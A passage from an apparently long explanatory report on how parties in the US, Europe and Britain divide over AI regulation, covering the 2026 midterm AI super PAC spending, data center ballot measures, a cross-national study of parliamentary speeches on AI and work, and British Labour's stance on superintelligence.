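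Democrats are divided too. The sharpest conflict over SB 1047 was among California Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it after the Democratic-controlled legislature passed it. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements.

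Independent evaluation follows a similar pattern. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a popular idea with support in both parties. Yet the four states that had passed laws on it by the fall of 2026 (California, Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia) all had Democratic governors and legislatures, and only Illinois required developers to be audited. California's SB 813 sets up a system for approving evaluators but doesn't require any company to hire one. Connecticut's law starts a pilot program, and Virginia's orders a study. In Republican-run Ohio, the proposed license would be voluntary. This fits the 2021 survey of state legislators, in which most Republicans preferred measures without binding rules.

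Geography, rather than party control, may explain some of the difference between states. Several of the leading AI companies are in California, and a state without any has less reason to write rules for them. But Illinois passed the strictest audit requirement even though it is not a center of frontier AI development, so party control probably matters too.

### Has the gap widened?

The California Senate provides the closest thing to a repeated measurement, because it voted on a frontier safety bill by the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, two years in a row. Of those voting, 23 percent opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and 22 percent opposed SB 53 in 2025, which is no sign of a widening partisan gap. However, SB 53 required much less of companies, so it might have been expected to win over a few Republicans if their attitudes had stayed the same. The two totals can't show whether attitudes hardened a little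 or the opponents disliked any duty of this kind.

The signs from 2026 conflict. In June, nearly a hundred Republican state legislators defended the states' power to regulate AI, against President Trump's wishes. But his "hoax" posts in September were a much stronger party cue than any that Republican legislators had received before the votes in the table. Most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions before those posts, so the sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first real chance to see whether Republicans outside Washington still vote for a bill like New York's.

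## What did the 2026 midterm elections show?

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their win to anger over data centers. Most Republicans backed by AI political groups lost their close races, and voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and a swing that large would probably have defeated many of the same Republicans even if AI had not been an issue.

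### The groups and their donors

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The best-known network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. According to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called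 American Mission.

Public First formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Gage reports, and Dario Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers also gave to the group's super PACs. Public First wants binding rules for the companies that build frontier AI. Since it wants support from both parties, it too has a committee for each: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

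Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attacked candidates they tied to the AI industry. AI workers and unions of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance. A related group, Guardrails Action, warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026). Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both are among the left-wing populists who, according to Gage, want Democrats to own the issue.

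### What the spending totals count

Published totals for the AI money differ widely because they cover different things. Gage's figure of $72.3 million is the independent spending on federal candidates that AI-focused super PACs had reported by November 6. At least in federal races, the groups that want stricter rules outspent the industry side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

The largest total, $250 million, combines AI with cryptocurrency, whose companies run their own super PACs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This agrees with White's spending tracker, which recorded $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). White's AI total and Gage's still differ by about $7 million, probably because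 the two trackers include slightly different groups.

Public First has claimed more than $63 million for itself. That can't all be reported spending on federal candidates, since the entire pro-regulation side reported only $44.4 million. Some of the rest may have gone to state races, where AI super PACs were also active, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). The nonprofit arm may also have spent money on other work. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the nonprofit could not be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

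Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives another figure, over $180 million. This is the amount AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups by late September, whether or not the groups had spent it.

By any of these counts, AI money was a small part of the election. Outside groups reported $4.0 billion in independent spending on House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Outside money, race by race* (2026), so the AI super PACs' $72.3 million was less than 2 percent. Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI company xAI, contributed more than $400 million to the midterms. That is more than any of the AI totals, so none of them can include it.

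### Advice to keep quiet

The strategists who had advised Democratic House candidates to avoid AI regulation feared a "tidal wave of spending", a phrase Goddard quoted, and a New York primary in June had given them reason to. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, even though Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without replacing him with an opponent of the law.

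The expected surge in general-election spending by AI groups never came. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two big networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, although its network still had $34 million.

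Many Democrats attacked technology companies anyway. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found such ads in 136 races for Congress or governor, at an estimated cost of $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wanted to show that the message worked, but its count does establish that Democrats used it.

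Most of these ads linked Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. They didn't necessarily go against the strategists' advice, which was about AI regulation. A candidate could call an opponent a friend of billionaires without taking a position on how companies should test their models.

The AI super PACs avoided the subject even more. Public First and Leading the Future spent over $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their ads "largely avoided" AI, according to Curi's *Three midterm tests of AI's political influence* (2026). Koltai examined more than 300 online ad campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). One ad said a Democrat in Utah had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters learned nothing from those ads about either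 candidate's views on AI, so their votes don't show what they thought of those views.

Tomorrow Together came closer to testing an argument about regulation. On October 29, five days before the election, it announced a $4 million ad campaign against four House Republicans: Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett of Michigan. The ads attacked their votes for the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, reported that the group's own polling in the four districts found voters more concerned about attempts to block state AI laws than about data centers. Voters also trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points.

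All four Republicans lost, but many people had already voted by the time the ads appeared. Nearly every House Republican had cast the same vote on the budget bill, and the four targets differed from the rest in how competitive their seats were, not in their records on AI.

### Party mattered more than AI policy

The table lists the main candidates whom the two big networks backed outside Leading the Future's safe seats, using results from Gage and Sataua.

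| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz (Florida) won; Gomez (California) lost | Graham (South Carolina), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) and Feely (Arizona) lost |
| Public First | Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Wiener (California) won | Ricketts (Nebraska) won; De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama) and Singer (Florida) lost |

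Five of the six Democrats won, and eight of the nine Republicans lost. Candidates' party therefore predicted the results much better than which side of the AI debate backed them. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks opposed each other, Leading the Future spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by 5 points, as expected of a Democrat in a good year for the party.

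Some of the spending was also too early to affect the general election. Leading the Future spent $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in a North Carolina primary, and Public First spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

The South Carolina Senate race is the best evidence of a backlash against AI money. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, according to White's tracker, though Gage puts the figure at $3.2 million based on federal filings. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, attacked Graham over the money, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent. A Democratic victory in such a conservative state is surprising, and the nickname may have helped.

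Yet Republicans also lost where AI groups had spent very little. In Kansas, the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future spent only $81,000 on Senator Roger Marshall, who lost. Many Republican donors wasted their money in 2026, whatever their industry. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, and Brown won. Republican-aligned groups outspent liberal ones by $360 million overall but still lost several expensive Senate races, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026).

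### A perfect record in a wave year

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim that all 11 of their targets lost, though that count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans.

If each of those nine Republicans had a 50 percent chance of losing, and the results were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be 0.5⁹, or about 0.2 percent. But in a bad year for the party, a vulnerable Republican might have a 90 percent chance of losing, which would raise the chance of all nine losing to 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. Results in different districts also move together with the national mood, which makes that outcome even more likely. Gage, too, warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

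The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the only Democrat among the targets, is more interesting because a swing against Republicans can't explain it. He had Leading the Future's support and lost a Los Angeles seat to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance may have contributed to his loss, but a challenge from the left raises many issues besides AI, and this was only one race.

It would help to compare the targets with similar Republicans whom the groups left alone. For each set of districts, researchers could calculate the change in the Republican margin from 2024 to 2026:

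effect of the ads ≈ (change in targeted districts) − (change in similar untargeted districts).

If the margin fell by 9 points in the targeted districts and by 8 in the others, the ads would have reduced the margin by about 1 point. That estimate would be rough with so few districts, and the groups may have chosen Republicans who were already in trouble. A better test would be to advertise only in a randomly chosen half of a list of competitive districts.

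Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has a similar weakness. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). By the day after the election, 13 of the 15 House Republicans on its list of losers were boosters, and Newsweek concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. But if 87 percent of all Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if boosters were no more likely to lose than anyone else. To support its conclusion, Newsweek would also need to count the Republicans who won, many of whom were probably boosters too.

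### Data centers on the ballot

The local measures are more direct evidence of what voters wanted, since nobody had to choose a party to vote on them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centers and other large projects. The measures were spread across ten states, but *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 in Ohio. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a $1 billion Meta project.

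Supporters of the limits worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). The results don't represent the whole country, because measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry. But they are lopsided enough to show that the anger in those places extended beyond a few activists.

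Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event covered by Mills that places restricting data centers did not lean clearly toward either party. Members of Congress were more divided on data centers, with Republicans averaging 3.64 on Newsweek's scale and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Only the data center split fits Carmines and Stimson's account, in which leaders divide before voters do.

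Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). One of them was Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium in Texas. The state's new Democratic senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state data center tax exemption whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost even though he had told regulators in September to stop issuing data center permits. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had also courted data centers before restricting them, won another term, so changing position late seems to have hurt less in the party that was ahead.

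In a Hart Research poll taken after the election, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). This is the clearest sign so far of competence ownership on data centers. But the poll was conducted for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, just after voters had rejected Republicans on nearly everything, so the lead may shrink once Democrats have to govern.

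### What 56 percent of voters meant

Stanciuc writes that NBC's exit poll asked how much "AI and data centers" had influenced people's choice for Congress. Fifty-six percent rated the influence as major or crucial, and 76 percent said they would be against having a new data center built near them. Gage's wording is almost the same. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the same NBC result as being about "AI data centers", and so does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) in its own report on exit polling. The difference matters because someone who thinks of AI in general may be worried about their job or about losing control of the technology, while someone who thinks of "AI data centers" may be worried only about a building and an electric bill. If the networks asked about "AI data centers", the 56 percent is no evidence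 that catastrophic risk influenced anyone's vote.

Other polls seem to contradict the result. In NBC's October poll, only 3 percent called AI data centers the country's most important issue. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last, at 1 percent, when his firm asked what drove people's votes.

As in the polls before the election, voters could take the issue seriously without ranking it first. Reason adds that many voters blame data centers for higher electricity prices, so some who named the cost of living may have had data centers in mind. Cygnal's respondents placed AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, though few had based their vote on the issue.

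The exit poll also can't show how many votes the issue changed. A loyal Democrat who dislikes data centers could truthfully call them a major factor in their vote, even if they would have voted Democratic anyway. CBS News found that most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for Republicans.

The issue may even have hurt Democrats who campaigned on it. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so a Democrat gained little by doing the same. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the subject, and they would have done worse anyway.

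### How the groups explained the result

After its losses, Leading the Future told reporters that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort and 2028 will show who actually cares", Gage reports, and it had more than $20 million left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

An industry group can also improve its record by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, advertised victories in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. This spending may make members of Congress more willing to listen to the group, but it doesn't show that the group can defeat candidates it opposes.

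That ability matters because a super PAC can influence politicians without spending anything, as the strategists' advice in September shows. After November, a Democrat who wants to regulate AI has less reason to fear an attack in a general election, but the threat in primaries is still credible because Bores lost one.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, but this leaves out that most of the Republicans it backed also lost. Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". It had more success getting Democrats to use the issue against Republicans than getting both parties to treat the money as unacceptable. Groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, although industry groups had spent $11 million supporting Democrats, according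 to Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026).

### The new Congress

Several new Democratic members have worked on frontier AI or campaigned on it. Scott Wiener wrote California's frontier safety bills, and Manny Rutinel sponsored Colorado's AI act. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. He wants a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, much like Bernie Sanders. El-Sayed won in a battleground state even though Alliance for a Better Future supported his Republican opponent with about $1 million, so a candidate can evidently take that position and win, at least in a year like 2026.

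Public First had hoped that Republicans who favor safety rules would win too, but of the five it listed, only Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, already a senator, did. The election therefore gave AI safety more Democratic supporters in Congress but few new Republican ones.

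## Do parties in other countries divide the same way?

Parties in other countries also disagree about AI, but seldom along the same lines as Democrats and Republicans. In parliamentary debates about AI and work, the radical left opposes most other parties, including the radical right. Britain is the country that differs most from the United States over the danger of losing control of AI. Its center-left prime minister endorsed warnings of that danger in November 2026, after politicians from several parties had urged him to go further than he has.

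### Speeches in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and Kenya, between January 2023 and April 2026. Searches for AI terms in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might be relevant. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speaker called AI a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party, although a speech can reveal it.

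The researchers checked the model against 728 human codings. On 538 speeches, it agreed with the lead human coder 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On 190 deliberately difficult speeches, it agreed with a second coder 85.8 percent of the time. Its labels for threats, opportunities and remedies scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong labels, where 1 is perfect. Errors on that scale could hide a small gap between parties but could hardly produce the large gaps the study found.

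Some parliaments are gloomier about AI than others, whichever parties sit in them. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Chueri and Törnberg estimated the probability p that a speech contains a given claim as

logit(p) = constant + year + party family + country + party,

where logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)]. The country term absorbs the general mood of, say, the Spanish parliament, so the party family term shows how far Spanish conservatives differ from other Spanish parties in the way that conservatives elsewhere do.

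AI remained a minor subject, though it rose from 1.06 percent of speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. The share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent, so speeches about AI and work went from about 0.2 percent of all speeches to about 0.6 percent. Liberals gave the subject slightly more attention than other party families, and greens and the radical left slightly less, but the margins of error overlap. If parties earn ownership through years of attention, as Petrocik argued, no family was ahead. A single party could still be ahead in its own country, since an average across 33 countries would not show it.

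### The radical left against most of the rest

The party families differed much more in what they said about AI. The table shows percentages of the speeches that expressed a clear view of AI's effect on work. These can add up to more than 100 because one speech can mention both threat and opportunity.

| Party family | AI as a threat | AI as an opportunity | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulate or restrict |
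| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Evenly split between restricting and enabling |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enable and invest, on balance |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats, radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enable and invest |

Across all parties, 55.2 percent of the proposed responses were about enabling AI or investing in it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers 2.3 percent. Compensation included shorter working hours, so Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 32-hour week would fall into that category.

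Surprisingly, radical-right parties talked about AI much as conservatives did, focusing on national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. They had an obvious reason to campaign against it, since earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support them. Both the radical right and the radical left fit Hobolt and de Vries's profile of an issue entrepreneur because they are far from the center, but only the radical left used the chance to campaign against AI. Having little to lose evidently isn't enough to make a party take up an issue, which probably also has to suit what the party already stands for. Right-wing American populists such as Josh Hawley, who warns about layoffs, look unusual by this standard.

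These speeches don't show where the parties stand on AI catastrophe. The final sample would have included a speech about human extinction only if it also mentioned work. The calls for regulation were mostly about subjects other than catastrophe. In an exploratory breakdown, the largest group, 36.1 percent, concerned copyright, the media and creative work, while 13.0 percent concerned software that manages workers and human oversight of that software. A radical-left party that wants to protect musicians from AI may have no view on testing frontier models, and a conservative party that wants more investment may favor such tests on security grounds. The speeches also end five months before the warnings of September 2026.

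### Parties in power sound more hopeful

Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to propose investment, while opposition parties talked more about threats and restriction. The difference held after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for party family, country and year, though it was smaller than the differences between party families. A government has to answer for economic growth and wants its AI strategy to look sensible.

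The pattern resembles the one among American voters, who worried less about AI when their own party held the White House. But the study compares different parties at least as much as it follows the same party over time, so it can't show that taking office changes what a party says. Parties that win office may have been more optimistic about AI to begin with. British Labour would make a good test because it moved from opposition to government in July 2024, in the middle of the study period, so researchers could compare its speeches before and after.

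### Voters agree more than parties do

In December 2025, researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about how governments should regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report that support for regulation was strong in all seven countries. The researchers also showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked them to choose between them. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers varied these features independently so that they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

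People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Left–right ideology made no difference to these choices or to support for regulation in general. British and German respondents preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference.

By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment in an older German survey, which interviewed 1,506 people by telephone in June 2023. NatCen, a British research institute, likewise cites work suggesting that ideology shapes support for AI regulation more than self-interest does.

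The two surveys measured politics differently: Lundgren and Tallberg used people's position on a left–right scale, while Cremaschi and colleagues grouped people by the party they intended to vote for. Someone can adopt a party's view without having a strong ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated the link between ideology and general support for regulation across all seven countries together, so if the left supported regulation more in Germany and the right supported it more in India, the two patterns could cancel out. Their result is good evidence against a worldwide left–right split among voters, but weaker evidence about any one country.

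### A broad majority in the European Parliament

The European Union passed its main AI law with broad cross-party support. In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The act bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses such as hiring, and places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

Members of the Parliament sit in groups with allied parties from other countries. The largest group held only about a quarter of the 705 seats, and the three largest (center-right, center-left and liberal) had about 420 members between them. Even if all of them voted yes, about a hundred of the yes votes must have come from other groups or from members without one. No single group could have passed the law alone, and none of the big ones can have opposed it as a bloc.

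Parties could still have supported the AI Act for different reasons. Chueri and Törnberg, citing Goldmann and Weissenbach's research on how parties treated AI in the 2024 European elections, expected left, green and social democratic parties to focus on worker protection and public regulation, where their reputations are strong. They expected liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats to focus on productivity and innovation. The speeches mostly matched these expectations, except that social democrats were more hopeful than predicted. A Christian democrat might therefore have backed the act to give companies one set of rules across Europe, while a green might have backed it to restrain those companies.

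Such differences matter more when lawmakers reopen a law. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed postponing the act's duties for high-risk uses. As with the original act, members may vote for postponement for different reasons. One may want technical standards to be ready before the duties begin, while another may hope the duties never begin.

### Where the British parties stand

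Five parties compete across most of Britain, but Labour governs alone because it won a large majority of seats in 2024. According to Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*, the Conservatives, then in power, favored a "light touch" in that year's election, while Labour, the centrist Liberal Democrats and the Greens wanted careful regulation, especially of frontier AI. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, did not mention AI in its manifesto.

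The Conservatives still had some claim to the safety issue because their prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up the government body that is now the AI Security Institute. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* noted that the party presented freer innovation and leadership in global AI safety as going together. Two years later, the party's emphasis had changed. In July 2026 its leader, Kemi Badenoch, warned that too much regulation would keep AI companies away, and said of the technology, "We can't control it" (Koopman, *Kemi Badenoch*, 2026).

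| Party | Rules for AI | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour (in government) | International agreement before a British AI law | More of them, with benefits for local communities |
| Conservatives | Avoid overregulation | Cut energy costs to attract them |
| Liberal Democrats | One framework for all sectors, with citizens' assemblies to guide some uses (2024) | – |
| Greens | Careful regulation (2024) | Pause new construction |
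| Reform UK | Not in the 2024 manifesto | – |

The Liberal Democrat position comes from Autonomy's *Manifesto Review*, which called the citizens' assemblies the party's most innovative idea.

The Greens have the most distinctive claim. In August 2026 their leader, Zack Polanski, urged the government to pause data center construction and accused Labour of putting "AI tech billionaires" ahead of communities short of water (Novara Media, *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on 'Energy Guzzling' Data Centres*, 2026). The Australian Greens make a similar demand in their campaign *Moratorium on AI Data Centres Now*, as do the New Zealand Greens in The Daily Blog's *Call For One-year Pause On Consenting New AI Data Centres*. These parties already have a reputation on water and energy, so the issue is easy for them to adopt.

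The Greens may not be the only party to oppose data centers. More than 32,000 people had signed a British petition against data centers outside the government's AI zones, and its complaints were about farmland, food security and the countryside (Cottle-Hunkin, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*). A rural Conservative or a Reform candidate could make those arguments as easily as a Green. The government replied in September that it would not pause approvals. In November the Labour chancellor, John Healey, repeated that the country needs more data centers but ruled out a "free-for-all" (Jarvis, 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*).

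Labour's rivals could also attack it over copyright. LabourList's *The first AI culture war is here* (2025) argued that if voters came to see a choice between economic growth and protecting artists, the Conservatives or Reform could accuse Labour of failing at both.

### Labour's argument with itself

In Britain, the clearest disagreement over superintelligence in the fall of 2026 was within the governing Labour Party. On September 8 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP), introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and 15 were former government ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says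 no* (Stan, 2026). The government said the bill was the wrong approach.

The American bill with the same aim had two sponsors, both from the left. The British letter is better evidence of agreement across parties, but signing a letter is easier than voting against party leaders. The seventy signatories are also a small share of the more than 1,400 people who sit in the two houses of Parliament.

Ministers also differed in tone. The week President Trump called the danger a hoax, the Labour minister Louise Haigh was preparing to urge governments to heed the experts' warnings (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax*, 2026). Two weeks later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle course (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

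Narayan also claimed that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centers and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan had overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train one. The government is also trying to fix the shortage of data centers by building more.

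### Burnham's call for human control

On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself in ways that people might not understand or control. He called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he will use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

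- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and published a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute's leaders wrote that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they were "highly uncertain", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). A recent cyberattack on the department that pays welfare benefits, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled, made the subject more urgent.

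The principles resemble what Democrats such as Chris Van Hollen proposed in the United States, but they don't yet bind any company. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

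"Humans must keep control" is close to a pure valence issue, a goal that nearly all voters share. The disputes are over details Burnham left open, such as whether tests are compulsory and who can stop a release. Avoiding them for now leaves rival parties little to attack, but it also makes it hard for voters to see how Labour differs from the others. The principles weren't only Labour's. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned him, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that a parliamentary committee's report had set out many of them two weeks before.

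Burnham's warning seems to contradict the finding that governing parties play down the threat from AI. Labour's domestic policies fit it better, since the government is expanding data centers and has resisted a ban. A government can support global safety rules without giving up the investment it wants, at least until other countries agree to the rules.

### Do more parties make ownership less likely?

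A party in a coalition shares the credit for any law with its partners and has to avoid positions that would drive them away. That would help explain why the radical left, which seldom governs, takes the hardest line on AI in the workplace while social democrats hedge. But ideology alone could also explain this pattern.

A multiparty system doesn't prevent associative ownership and may even encourage it, because a small party can build its whole identity around one problem. In Belgium, which is nearly always governed by coalitions, nearly everyone in the Flemish survey thought of the Greens when they thought of the environment. But with many parties, an issue is less likely to belong only to one of the two sides competing to run the country. If the British Greens came to own the issue of data centers, Labour could copy part of their policy without conceding anything to the Conservatives,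 whereas Republicans who copy a Democratic policy help make the case for their only serious rival.

Having several parties can have different effects from having a coalition government. Britain has several parties, but Labour governs alone, so it could pass a frontier AI law without any other party's votes and would take all of the credit or blame.

Chueri and Törnberg did not test either effect, but their data would allow a first attempt. Political scientists often measure how divided a parliament is by its effective number of parties,

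N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … ),

where each s is one party's share of the seats. Two equal parties give N = 2, and parties with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the seats give N = 1/0.30, or about 3.3. For each country, researchers could calculate how far warnings about AI come from a single party, allowing for that party's size, and see whether this concentration falls as N rises. With only 33 countries the answer would be rough, because countries with many parties also differ in their unions, their wealth and the size of their AI industries.

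Even a clear result would describe only politicians, and voters may not have noticed which parties are trying to claim the issue. To find out, pollsters in several countries would have to ask voters the two questions from the Belgian research: which party comes to mind on an issue, and which would handle it best. They would have to ask both questions separately about jobs, data centers and loss of control.

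## What happened to other risks once a party owned them?

Climate change, Covid-19 and damage to the ozone layer all worried Americans in both parties at first. Climate change became a Democratic issue over about twenty years, while Covid-19 divided the parties within months. The ozone layer stayed a shared concern, and the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty that protects it. The three risks differed in who paid to reduce them, how visible the harm was, how concentrated the industry was, and whether voters in both parties stayed worried. AI can be compared with them on the same points.

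| Vote | Yes–no | Party difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1988 | 83–0 | 0 |
| Senate, money to secure Soviet weapons, 1991 | 86–8 | 22 at most |
| House, Waxman–Markey climate bill, 2009 | 219–212 | 78 |
| Senate, CARES Act (Covid-19 relief), March 2020 | 96–0 | 0 |
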